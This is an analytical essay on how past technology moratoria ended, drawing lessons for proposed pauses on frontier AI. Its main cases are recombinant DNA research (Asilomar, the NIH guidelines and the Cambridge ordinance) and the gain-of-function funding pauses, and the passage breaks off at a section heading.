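# What happens when time-limited technology moratoria expire

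## What a moratorium is and how one can end

A moratorium is a temporary or provisional ban on a specified activity. The word comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could give a debtor more time to pay. It now applies to stoppages of almost any kind, and states have agreed to moratoria on whaling, nuclear tests and new territorial claims in Antarctica.

In science and technology, a moratorium (or pause) usually starts because an activity has developed faster than the rules for it. A government, a research funder, a company or the scientists themselves temporarily stop the work so that somebody can study the risks and write rules. Some pauses have led to requirements backed by penalties, while after others the work simply resumed. Proposals to pause frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) mostly rest on the hope that good rules will be ready when the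 pause ends. Older pauses are the best evidence of how reasonable that hope is.

### Scope, actors and termination conditions

Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, set out what they describe as the first general framework for analyzing moratoria. Their immediate interest was climate engineering, the deliberate modification of the global climate to reduce warming. They collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on it and found that most did not explain what the pause would achieve. As recently as April 2026, the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering, according to the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *Governance and Policy* page. To compare such proposals, Herzog and Parson describe any moratorium by three basic parts: its scope, its actors and its termination conditions.

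The scope of a moratorium is the set of activities that must stop. Setting it is difficult because a broad scope stops valuable work, while a narrow one misses newer techniques. Both problems arose in efforts to restrict human cloning after Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. A 1998 U.S. Senate bill would have made it a crime to create human embryos by the same method for any purpose. Drug companies, medical organizations and research groups campaigned against the bill, and a filibuster blocked it. Some states and countries did pass restrictions, but the narrowly drafted ones did not cover newer techniques.

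A moratorium involves those who adopt it and those it binds. These can be the same people, as when researchers agree among themselves to stop, and they then often have only persuasion to enforce the agreement. A government or funder that stops other people's work can use law or money. A moratorium's coverage is the share of those able to carry on the activity who are bound by it, and it can be low even when the moratorium is legally binding.

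A moratorium's termination conditions determine what ends it. Herzog and Parson give examples of a duration (ten years), an outside event (observed warming beyond 2.5 degrees Celsius) and a decision procedure (a majority vote at an annual meeting), and a moratorium can combine them. A group of scientists writing in *Nature* did so in 2019, when they called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing, meaning changes to sperm, eggs or embryos that produce genetically modified children. The Los Angeles Times (2019) described a temporary stop with no firm expiration, while The Transmitter reported a five-year period after which governments could approve specific uses. The two descriptions are compatible because the fixed period was only the first stage. After it, each country would decide for itself, under certain conditions, whether to allow heritable editing, and could conclude that it should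 never be allowed.

Some moratoria have no end date. The Climate Overshoot Commission, an international panel, proposed a moratorium on large-scale solar geoengineering and named two general preconditions for going ahead: enough knowledge and an adequate governance framework. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) defended this as about the best anyone could do, since nobody can specify in advance exactly what knowledge or governance would be enough. That seems right about the knowledge. But it leaves open who decides when the conditions are met, and without a named decision-maker such a moratorium could run indefinitely.

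People often disagree about how long a moratorium should last because they disagree about its purpose. According to a Just Security discussion of solar geoengineering, people who want to prevent deployment will try to make a moratorium as hard as possible to lift, while those who want a safe space for research will prefer a lighter one, such as a moratorium with a fixed period.

A termination condition fixes when a pause ends but does little to settle what the law is afterward. The default at expiry is the legal position if nobody acts when the pause ends, which either allows the activity again or keeps it forbidden. When a two-year statute lapses, for example, the activity is legal again. But if a funder refuses all grants until a review board has approved them, and the board never meets, the work stays stopped.

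### Bans, regulations and delays

SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* makes the usual distinction that a moratorium is temporary and a ban is permanent, so only a moratorium needs conditions for lifting it. In politics, people blur this distinction, sometimes on purpose. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997), a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan remarked that "moratorium" sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

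American restrictions on fetal and embryo research show how hard it can be to tell a temporary stop from a lasting one. In 1974 Congress halted certain fetal research until a national commission had made recommendations. The commission reported, and the regulations that followed required an Ethics Advisory Board to review the more contentious proposals. The board lost its budget in 1980 and was never replaced, so proposals that needed its approval could not get it. In 1985 Congress imposed a further stop, pending the views of a new congressional bioethics committee. That committee lost its funding in 1989 without having issued a report, and the stop stayed in place until 1993.

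The two studies label these episodes in opposite ways. Herzog and Parson call the years after 1980 a de facto moratorium and the 1985 law a prohibition. Cook-Deegan calls the years after 1980 a ban, and the 1985 law a moratorium that became a ban once its committee was gone. Cook-Deegan's label fits the 1985 law better, because Congress had tied the stop to a committee whose work was supposed to inform the next decision. The choice is less clear for the earlier period. A new board would have made it possible to resume the work at any time, but for years no official created one.

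A restriction's wording and legal form can also affect how easily it ends. From the mid-1980s, the committee that reviewed gene therapy for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stated that it would "not at present entertain proposals" for inherited genetic changes in humans. Germany made such changes a crime. When researchers proposed in 1995 to prevent children from inheriting a mitochondrial disease by moving the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg, Cook-Deegan noted that the American committee could simply announce a change of policy, while Germany's parliament would have to amend a statute. Even so, he described the American position, by then ten years old, as a de facto ban. Keller and Appelman (2026) observe in *An anatomy of digital technology bans* that measures called bans are themselves rarely complete prohibitions.

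A regulation differs from both because it lets the activity continue under conditions. A delay involves no prohibition. The negotiators of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for instance, left mining out because they thought the subject controversial and premature. Cases are harder to classify when officials stop approvals without formally announcing a stop. In 1999 twelve European Union member states, enough to block approvals, declared that they would suspend new authorizations of genetically modified crops until stricter rules were in place. The EU's official position was that no moratorium existed, only the "normal process of assessment". Herzog and Parson count it as a moratorium anyway, which seems fair because the states had announced both a stop and a condition for lifting it.

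### Three purposes and twelve cases

Most earlier work on moratoria described single cases, and Herzog and Parson found only three works that tried to generalize. Two of these, including Cook-Deegan's, relied on two cases each, and Herzog and Parson judged the evidence in the third, a work on international law, to be perfunctory. They assembled twelve cases of their own, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology, and sorted them by the moratorium's purpose.

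People call for a risk-management moratorium when they fear a serious harm that nobody yet understands well. Supporters think that controls are missing and that continuing makes matters worse, usually because the activity is spreading fast. In that situation, one laboratory achieves little by stopping alone, so the pause has to be collective. It should cover the dangerous work but allow research that measures the danger, and it should last long enough for outsiders to trust the assessment. People in the field often support such a pause, some because they share the worry and others because they expect harsher rules from outside if they do nothing.

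A principled-conflict moratorium is one sought by opponents who think the activity is wrong regardless of its consequences. They would prefer a ban but lack the support for one, so they settle for a pause and recruit allies who worry about risk. Research does little to change their position. Opponents of commercial whaling, for example, still objected during the moratorium even though the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee repeatedly reported that whalers could hunt some species without risking their extinction.

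Negotiators use a bargaining moratorium to protect a deal they have not yet reached. Each party knows its interests fairly well and wants an agreement, but each may be tempted in the meantime to do something that would wreck it. In Antarctica, seven countries had claimed territory, some of the claims overlapped, and states had a reason to build bases just to strengthen their claims. The 1959 treaty left existing claims as they were and barred new or larger ones while it remained in force, so countries could no longer gain territory by building bases.

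Seven of the twelve cases fit one type cleanly. The other five are mixed and appear in two rows below.

| Type in Herzog and Parson | Cases that fit it cleanly | Mixed cases that partly fit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Recombinant DNA research; gain-of-function virus research | Ocean dumping of radioactive waste; whaling; human cloning; EU genetically modified crops |
| Principled conflict | Fetal research | Ocean dumping of radioactive waste; whaling; human cloning; Antarctic mining |
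| Bargaining | Antarctic territorial claims; nuclear testing; US–Mexico offshore oil and gas; a class of intellectual-property complaints at the World Trade Organization | Antarctic mining; EU genetically modified crops |

Moratoria are hard to classify by purpose, because the stated purpose may not be the actual one. Lieberman, Gray and Groom, in *Moratoria in international politics* (2011), compared the whaling and EU crop moratoria and found that both formally postponed a decision until more research was done. They concluded that, in practice, the crop moratorium calmed a political dispute and the whaling moratorium morally condemned the killing of whales. When a moratorium serves a purpose like these, finishing the research will not by itself end it.

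The sample also has limits. Herzog and Parson included only moratoria that had taken effect since about the middle of the twentieth century, had stirred significant American or international debate, and had an adequate literature. These criteria exclude local pauses that lapsed unnoticed, so the sample probably understates how often that happens. All five science and technology cases come from biology. Only two of the twelve cases are clean risk-management cases, the type closest to most proposals for pausing a new technology, and the US government's pause on funding virus research was still running when they wrote. The framework is therefore more useful for its terms for describing moratoria than as evidence of how pauses usually turn out.

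### Five endings

The three types concern why a pause begins. On what comes afterwards, Herzog and Parson mention three possibilities: prohibition, resumption, and resumption under limits or controls. That is too coarse for judging whether a pause produced rules, since "controls" can mean anything from a criminal statute to a pamphlet, and since many pauses reach their end date only to start again. Five endings cover the ground better:

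1. Binding rules: the activity resumes under new requirements that an authority can enforce with a penalty, such as a fine, a lost licence or lost funding.
2. Guidance without legal force: the activity resumes, and a public body or professional group has published standards for it, but nobody can penalize those who ignore them.
3. Quiet resumption: the activity becomes permitted again with no new enforceable rule in place.
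4. Extension: those in charge renew the pause at or before its end, without settling the question that caused it.
5. Permanent ban: the prohibition stays and no longer has a termination condition.

Read literally, the definition of quiet resumption also covers guidance, which is not enforceable either. Pauses that produced published standards count as guidance here, and only those that produced neither standards nor rules count as quiet resumption. The distinction matters because guidance can later become binding, for example when a funder makes compliance a condition of its grants. The list includes extension, although it is not strictly an end, because the promised date has passed and anyone who supported the pause on the basis of that date now knows how reliable it was.

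The same pause can also fall into different categories depending on when someone checks its outcome. Suppose a parliament bans delivery drones over cities for two years so that its aviation agency can study noise and crashes and propose rules. The pause expires before the agency finishes the study, and flights resume under the old law. Someone who checks one year after the pause ended will record a quiet resumption. In the third year, the agency publishes a voluntary code on flying heights. In the seventh, a drone falls into a school playground, and parliament passes a licensing law with heavy fines. Someone who checks after ten years will record binding rules.

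Both observers describe correctly what they see, but the later one may credit the pause with a law that the accident brought about. The pause deserves part of the credit if the law's drafters took their height limits from the agency's old study, but very little if they started afresh. Conversely, a rule may look solid after one year, but a government can relax or repeal it within ten. A judgment about how a pause ended should therefore state when the outcome was assessed, and a claim that the pause caused the rules needs separate evidence.

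### The main cases

Four groups of cases supply most of the evidence on technology pauses:

- In recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources, scientists voluntarily put off certain experiments from July 1974 until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.
- In gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that may make a dangerous virus more transmissible or more harmful, influenza researchers stopped voluntarily in 2012, and the US government paused funding in 2014 until it had a new policy.
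- In police facial recognition, California barred officers for three years from using the technology with body cameras, and Virginia restricted its use by local police.
- In autonomous vehicles, the suspensions of Uber's testing in 2018 and Cruise's driverless cars in 2023 each fell on a single company while its competitors could carry on.

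## When a rule counts as binding: recombinant DNA

Cook-Deegan observed that biomedical researchers who hear the word "moratorium" tend to think first of recombinant DNA. The 1974 pause led to rules, but NIH, which funded most of the research, issued them as guidelines rather than regulations, and Congress never passed a law on the subject. How strictly the rules bound a laboratory depended on who funded its work and, in a few places, on which city it was in.

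### The 1974 letter

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from two sources with enzymes and joining the pieces. They then put the result into a bacterium, which copies it while multiplying. In 1970 Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus. When his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, an instructor telephoned Berg to argue against it, and Berg dropped the experiment. In 1973 other laboratories were splicing genes in bacteria, and scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

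The committee replied with a public letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). Its eleven signers worried in particular about *E. coli*, a bacterium in common laboratory use. It also lives in the human gut, and it can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily putting off two types of experiment:

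- putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into bacteria that did not already carry them, or building new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as plasmids (small rings of DNA found in bacteria)

Experiments with other animal DNA could go ahead, though the signers wanted researchers to weigh them carefully. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated any of these risks and that they were asking colleagues to postpone, and perhaps abandon, worthwhile work.

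The letter states its condition for ending the deferral twice, and the second version is easier to satisfy. Near the top, the deferral lasts until scientists have evaluated the hazards better or have found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. At the end, it lasts until there have been "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the open questions. Neither version specifies who decides when the condition has been met. This mattered little in practice, because the signers also asked for an NIH committee to write guidelines and for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the pause something close to an end date.

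Scientists seem to have kept to the agreement. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan says more cautiously that no violations are known. Probably no one can claim more than that, since the signers had set up no inspections or reporting.

### Asilomar

The meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975. The organizers invited about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, including 60 from outside the United States. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

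Participants agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk, with precautions ranging from laboratory coats and no eating at the bench at the lowest level to airlocks, showers on leaving and treatment of exhaust air and waste at the highest. Riskier experiments also required biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive or spread outside the laboratory. Work with DNA from mammals and birds, for example, required the second-highest level and weakened bacteria, because such DNA might contain hidden viruses. Most work with DNA from cold-blooded animals was allowed one level lower.

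The organizers admitted that these estimates were partly intuitive. They proposed starting with strict precautions and tightening or loosening them as evidence came in.

Some experiments were off limits altogether. Researchers were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, clone DNA containing toxin genes, or grow more than ten liters of bacteria able to make a harmful product. The 1974 letter had already deferred work on toxin genes, but the limits on dangerous organisms and large volumes were new. Work on animal viruses and most work on antibiotic resistance, which the letter had also deferred, could resume under containment. Every recombinant experiment now had a recommended level of containment, including the many that the letter had not covered, so scientists faced restrictions on more of their work after the pause than during it.

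The successor rules were also ready in time. According to Cook-Deegan, the NIH committee met on the day the conference ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. It is less clear how seriously researchers took them. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, still described the Asilomar agreements as voluntary, and wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were "losing their hold on the scientists" by the spring of 1976. He had an interest in saying so, because he had issued the NIH guidelines before the agency finished the environmental review that federal law appeared to require. Opponents filed two suits over the research in 1977. In one, which sought to block a study of the risks, the court accepted the late review and refused an injunction.

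### The guidelines of 1976

NIH released its guidelines on June 23, 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. They took effect that day for NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). They were stricter than the Asilomar statement and again listed experiments that nobody was to perform for the time being. NIH planned to send copies to about 25,000 grantees and contractors and to ask journal editors to have authors describe the containment they had used.

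Fredrickson chose guidelines over regulations because regulations carry formal penalties and are slow to change, and he expected the science to move fast. The guidelines mostly used "should", though some instances were changed to "shall" after a public hearing in February 1976. NIH was not required to hold that hearing, and many scientists resented it.

The choice did not bring the flexibility Fredrickson wanted, at least at first. NIH had left out any procedure for revising the guidelines. They needed revision within six months, by Fredrickson's account, but stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years while officials, scientists and environmental groups argued over how to change them.

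### Cambridge: a local pause that ended in law

On the day NIH released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on recombinant DNA research, for which Harvard was planning a special laboratory. After a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by activists who wanted a much broader stop, reported that it was a "good faith" moratorium and covered only experiments that needed the two highest of NIH's four levels of physical containment (P3 and P4). Work already under way at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could continue. The activists objected that NIH had drawn the line between more and less dangerous work without measuring the danger of either.

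The council later extended the moratorium by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Unlike many extensions, this one had a definite use, because a citizen review board was still at work. City manager James Sullivan, who had to set up the board, told the council that some people wanted it made up of supporters and opponents of the research (Sullivan, 1976). It instead consisted of residents with no stake in the research. The board had seven members according to Cambridge Day (nine according to Science for the People), including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides like a jury, and in December unanimously recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some additions.

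The council passed an ordinance on February 7, 1977, exactly seven months after voting for the pause. Mayor Alfred Vellucci first proposed a complete ban. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that when the ban failed, Vellucci voted with the other eight members for the board's version but filed an affidavit recording his continued opposition.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the federal recommendations mandatory in the city. It applied to all recombinant DNA experiments there, regardless of who funded them. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. Institutions had to write a safety manual, train their staff, try to monitor whether the bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers, and report unusual illnesses. A new city committee reviewed every proposal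 and could visit the laboratories. The most hazardous experiments, including any that needed P4 containment, remained banned. If NIH later lowered the containment level it had assigned to an experiment in 1976, the change would apply in Cambridge only after the city committee approved it.

In this case there is good evidence that the pause shaped the law. The council created the board in the same vote that imposed the moratorium, and the ordinance incorporates articles I to V of the board's report by number.

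The ordinance has also lasted. By 1981 the council was debating how to enforce it against companies, and one councilor argued that private industry could not be left to regulate itself, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The ordinance loosened over time. The version in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) includes a 1993 provision under which changes to the federal definitions count as approved unless the commissioner acts on them within sixty days. Earlier, the stricter rule had stayed in place when officials did nothing.

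The city lost Tom Maniatis, then a young Harvard professor, who moved to a laboratory in New York State because of the controversy. He went on to develop important methods for isolating genes, Gizmodo recounts.

### Grading the rules by enforceability

The NIH guidelines were binding on laboratories that an authority could penalize for ignoring them, and only advice to the others.

The NIH guidelines bound the agency's grantees, who could lose their funding. NIH could not use this threat against researchers it did not fund, but it supported most of the work in this field. In the fall of 1976, the other federal research agencies agreed to apply the same guidelines to research they supported or conducted. Johnson (1982) explained in a briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, that although the guidelines were not law, an agency could enforce them on anyone who received federal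 funds.

Officials also looked for a way to regulate everyone else. Representatives and lawyers from the regulatory agencies reviewed existing statutes on workplace safety, toxic substances, the transport of hazardous materials and public health. In *Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology*, Fredrickson (1977) told a Senate subcommittee that no existing law or combination of laws clearly covered all of the research. The agencies recommended a new statute that would require projects to be registered and facilities to be licensed.

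In the meantime the government offered companies an incentive to follow the guidelines. In January 1977 the Patent Office promised to speed up recombinant DNA applications by as much as six months for applicants who certified that they were complying. The Department of Commerce's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* acknowledged that the guidelines had no legal effect on private research. The certificate could also leave out some provisions, so a company that had one might be following only part of the guidelines. The document explained that the guidelines required researchers to disclose their plans to the government, which could not reliably keep them secret. Disclosure might then count as publication, which would destroy patent rights in most foreign countries.

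Most companies did say they would comply, but accounts differ on whether they had a choice. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says federal regulators compelled private laboratories to follow the guidelines. But Johnson described industry's compliance as voluntary in 1982, and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in 1978 that companies faced no imposed restrictions. The latter two accounts seem more reliable because they were written at the time and fit the agencies' finding about existing law.

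Scientists also faced the possibility of a law. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills, including one that would have stopped all the research until its risks had been assessed. In February 1977 Fredrickson invited leading scientists to NIH to read passages from the draft legislation, including its heavy penalties. According to Cook-Deegan, Fredrickson held that scientists who disliked NIH's committee should consider the alternative. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither reached the floor. More scientists were coming to believe the danger was low, the first useful genes had been cloned, and scientists lobbied hard against the bills.

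It is hard to say how much the threat of legislation contributed to compliance. It probably mattered in 1977, but it cannot fully explain why companies complied, because Johnson found most of them still doing so in 1982, when no bill had come close to passing for four years. By then, however, the rules were much lighter and easier to comply with.

| Instrument | Whom it reached | What a violator could lose | Grade |
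|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge ordinance | Everyone doing the work in the city | $200 a day, and use of the laboratory | Binding by law |
| NIH guidelines as a funding condition | Federal laboratories, grantees and contractors | Federal funding | Binding through money |
| Faster patent handling | Inventors who asked for it | The faster handling | Incentive |
| NIH guidelines as followed by companies | Companies that chose to comply | Reputation | Guidance |
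| Bills in Congress | Nobody, unless enacted | Nothing, unless enacted | Threat |

### The two known breaches

Written penalties have little effect if nobody applies them. In practice, two known violations of the NIH guidelines had very different outcomes.

The first took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where researchers were racing several other groups to clone the gene for insulin. In January 1977 NIH's committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, that made cloning much easier. The guidelines also required the NIH director to certify the plasmid, which he had not yet done. News of the approval reached the laboratory by telephone, and Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, took it to mean that he could use the plasmid. He used it to clone the rat insulin gene, and a colleague used it to clone another gene.

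The laboratory learned of the mistake on February 4 but kept working with the material until at least early March. On March 19, after one of the laboratory heads spoke informally with NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. The team then repeated the cloning with an inferior plasmid that NIH had certified, and announced its success in May without mentioning the breach. The head of NIH's recombinant DNA office apparently found out in September, when a reporter from *Science* called. The university and NIH investigated and took no further action. By then, NIH had certified pBR322, and the data showed that it was safer than the permitted alternatives.

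Eighteen years later, the university faced a more serious possible consequence, the loss of its insulin patents. It had sued the drug company Eli Lilly over them, and in 1995 a federal judge ruled that researchers had knowingly gone on using the plasmid and had presented data from it as coming from the certified one, and held the patents unenforceable for that reason. Cook-Deegan, writing while the appeal was pending, thought the university might lose its patent rights because of the breach. But the appeals court reversed the ruling on enforceability in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (Lourie, 1997). The university still lost the case, partly because its patent did not adequately describe the human gene it claimed. The people involved had to repeat an experiment and answer questions from investigators and a Senate subcommittee, and the university had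 to defend its conduct in court. As far as the record shows, none of them lost a grant over the breach.

Martin Cline's case was more serious. Cline headed hematology at the University of California, Los Angeles, and wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by inserting genes into patients' cells. Four outside reviewers judged the plan premature. In July 1980, he treated one patient in Israel and one in Italy while the university's ethics board was still considering the plan. The board rejected it the day after the last treatment. Cline had used recombinant DNA after telling the Israeli hospital's reviewers and both patients that the treatment would not involve it.

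Cline resigned as department chair and lost several grants. For three years, he had to include the report of the investigation with any application for federal money, recombinant DNA work or research on patients. Cook-Deegan considered the damage to Cline's reputation the main punishment. Most of the penalty was for breaking the rules that protect patients, which were formal regulations. The case shows that NIH would take money away from a prominent scientist, but it is weaker evidence that NIH would have done so for breaking the recombinant DNA guidelines alone.

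A third case, which turned out not to be a breach, suggests that it might have. An environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed agreement on file for Charles Thomas, a Harvard researcher who openly called the dangers imaginary. Investigators concluded that Thomas's laboratory had followed the guidelines throughout and that the paperwork had gone missing. His recombinant DNA grants were nevertheless on hold for five months, and he lost more research time than the UCSF team that had broken the guidelines.

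NIH could impose a heavy penalty, but it was weak at detecting violations and depended on other people to report them. Reporters exposed both real violations, and in the UCSF case even the university's safety committee heard about the problem through rumors.

### From strict rules to exemptions

The revised guidelines finally took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment requirements for others and included a procedure for further changes. Institutions got back some responsibility for enforcing the guidelines, and NIH's committee gained fourteen members, six of whom were not biologists.

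After that, the rules loosened quickly. Johnson lists three rounds:

- In January 1980 NIH lowered containment for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain used in about 80 percent of studies. Many researchers no longer had to send NIH the details.
- In November 1980 it lowered containment again and simplified reporting.
- In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 and a few other hosts.

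If the 80 percent figure still held, the last step took most recombinant DNA research out of the guidelines, five years after NIH issued them.

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed both the 1974 letter and the Asilomar statement, proposed with Allan Campbell to go further by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code and abolishing all penalties. A working group disagreed, and its chair, Susan Gottesman, wrote an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The committee adopted her alternative in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3, which left a narrow set of rules that NIH could still enforce.

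After the Cline affair, NIH's committee also began reviewing gene therapy, and by December 1996 it had considered 149 proposed treatments. By then NIH (1996) had proposed to end the committee's approval of individual experiments because the Food and Drug Administration was also reviewing them.

### Precaution, or a way of keeping the law out

On the favorable reading, the handling of recombinant DNA research is a model of precaution. The Asilomar organizers, among them Berg and Maxine Singer, had said that standards should start high and change as knowledge improved, and this is roughly what happened. Cook-Deegan called the guidelines a "remarkable success" because they adapted to evidence and most scientists respected them. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic disease.

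The absence of an epidemic is limited evidence for the favorable reading. If the danger was always small, as most scientists soon concluded, there would have been no epidemic without the guidelines either. The procedure is better evidence. Scientists stopped before anyone was hurt, wrote down what would have to change, and relaxed the rules for reasons they could state in public.

Critics objected to who was making the decisions and to what they left out. According to the law journal article *Germ Line Gene Editing*, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy "in private". The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought that NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it would regulate research it also funded. Others thought the questions were too narrow. The Asilomar statement covers how to contain organisms, but not whether people should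 alter human genes or who should profit. In 1980 the general secretaries of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organizations wrote to President Carter that no government body was properly addressing the ethical questions. A presidential commission took up some of these questions, but only after the research had been running for years.

The critics seem right about this. NIH held hearings and later brought in members of the public, but scientists had already decided at Asilomar that the work would resume. The narrow membership also made the rules stricter than necessary, which few critics expected. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted the guidelines had not consulted experts on infection, who could have told them that K-12 was very unlikely to cause an epidemic.

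The charge that self-regulation prevented legislation also has some merit. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and Fredrickson openly hoped nobody would revive them. Luck played a part too, because Congress was considering its strongest measures in the spring of 1977, while UCSF was keeping quiet about its breach. Cook-Deegan thought news of the breach might have led to a law with more central and less flexible review, and that such a law would have been a serious mistake.

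The Cambridge case gives some idea of what a national law might have contained. A board of residents with no background in the research studied the question for four months and recommended NIH's own guidelines with a few additions. A similar national statute would probably have imposed much the same requirements on laboratories, but it would also have covered companies and given somebody the authority to inspect them.

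## Ending on a condition: the gain-of-function funding pause

The recombinant DNA pause had a planned meeting to aim for, but some pauses have no set date and end only when a specified event occurs. Outsiders can easily check some events, such as a temperature passing a threshold. But when the event is an official act, such as issuing a policy, the officials responsible for it control when the pause ends. The activity stays forbidden until they act, so any delay hurts the people who have stopped work.

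Research on making viruses more dangerous has gone through three pauses of this kind. Influenza researchers stopped voluntarily in 2012, the US government withheld funding from 2014 to 2017, and a broader federal suspension that began in May 2025 was still in force in early December 2026. Each pause was to end once a set of rules was in place, and those who had called the pause also decided whether the rules were good enough.

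### Sixty days that became a year

In 2011 laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately produced viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people, and the researchers wanted to learn whether it could acquire that ability in nature. That December a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended that journals publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work.

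On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and more than thirty colleagues announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would stop such work for 60 days. They wanted to explain its benefits and their precautions, and to give governments time to decide what to do. Sixty days was never likely to be enough, and in February participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva agreed to continue the pause without setting a new end date. From then on its end depended on a condition, but nobody had stated that condition precisely or appointed anyone to judge whether it had been met.

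The researchers themselves judged whether the condition had been met. In January 2013, forty of them declared the pause over because, they said, it had achieved its aims in some countries and was close to doing so in others. They asked colleagues not to restart the work in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for it, including the United States, and not to restart US-funded research abroad.

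Most countries had no specific rules for this research at that point. The scientists had a reasonable case for not waiting longer, since a pause that can't end until every government acts may never end. Their request also kept the pause in place in some of the countries where it mattered most. But the pause was delaying their own work, and, as with the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, they had set up no outside body that could tell them to keep waiting.

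A month later, in February 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, published the American rules, a framework for reviewing proposals before funding them. At first it covered only research likely to produce H5N1 viruses that could spread between mammals through respiratory droplets. HHS added H7N9, another bird flu, later that year. Twenty months after issuing the rules, the government stopped the research again, this time including work on coronaviruses.

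### The funding pause of 2014

Accidents at federal laboratories helped bring about the second pause. In the summer of 2014 the public learned that dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might have been exposed to live anthrax, that another CDC laboratory had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and that forgotten vials of smallpox virus had turned up in a storage room on the NIH campus. These accidents weakened the argument that good laboratories could reliably contain an enhanced virus, although none of them involved gain-of-function experiments.

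On October 17 the White House announced that the government would release no new money for certain projects until it adopted a policy on them. The pause covered projects reasonably expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). (MERS and SARS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Researchers could still test naturally occurring strains, unless they expected the tests to have one of these effects. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project urgently needed for public health or national security. The government asked scientists with other sources of money to pause such work voluntarily.

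The pause was to end when the government adopted a policy, but the condition did not specify what the policy had to contain. Under a literal reading, a one-page memorandum permitting all of the paused research would have met it. But the announcement also laid out a process in which the biosecurity board would advise the government and the National Academies would hold public meetings. Officials expected this to take about a year.

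The pause lasted three years and two months. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, describes the main steps in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The board commissioned a 1,000-page risk-benefit assessment, the Academies held two symposia, and the board finished its recommendations in June 2016, twenty months into the pause. On January 9, 2017, eleven days before the Obama administration left office, the White House issued guidance on how departments should review such research before funding it. Under this guidance, a department could end the pause by adopting a suitable review procedure. HHS took eleven more months to write one. It issued its framework on December 19, 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

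Almost half of the pause therefore came after the advisers had finished. The change of administration probably explains some of the delay, but the amount of drafting does not, since the final framework was only six pages long, according to CIDRAP. No official faced a deadline, and the people who most needed the framework were a few virologists with little influence over when HHS finished it.

### Who decided what the pause covered

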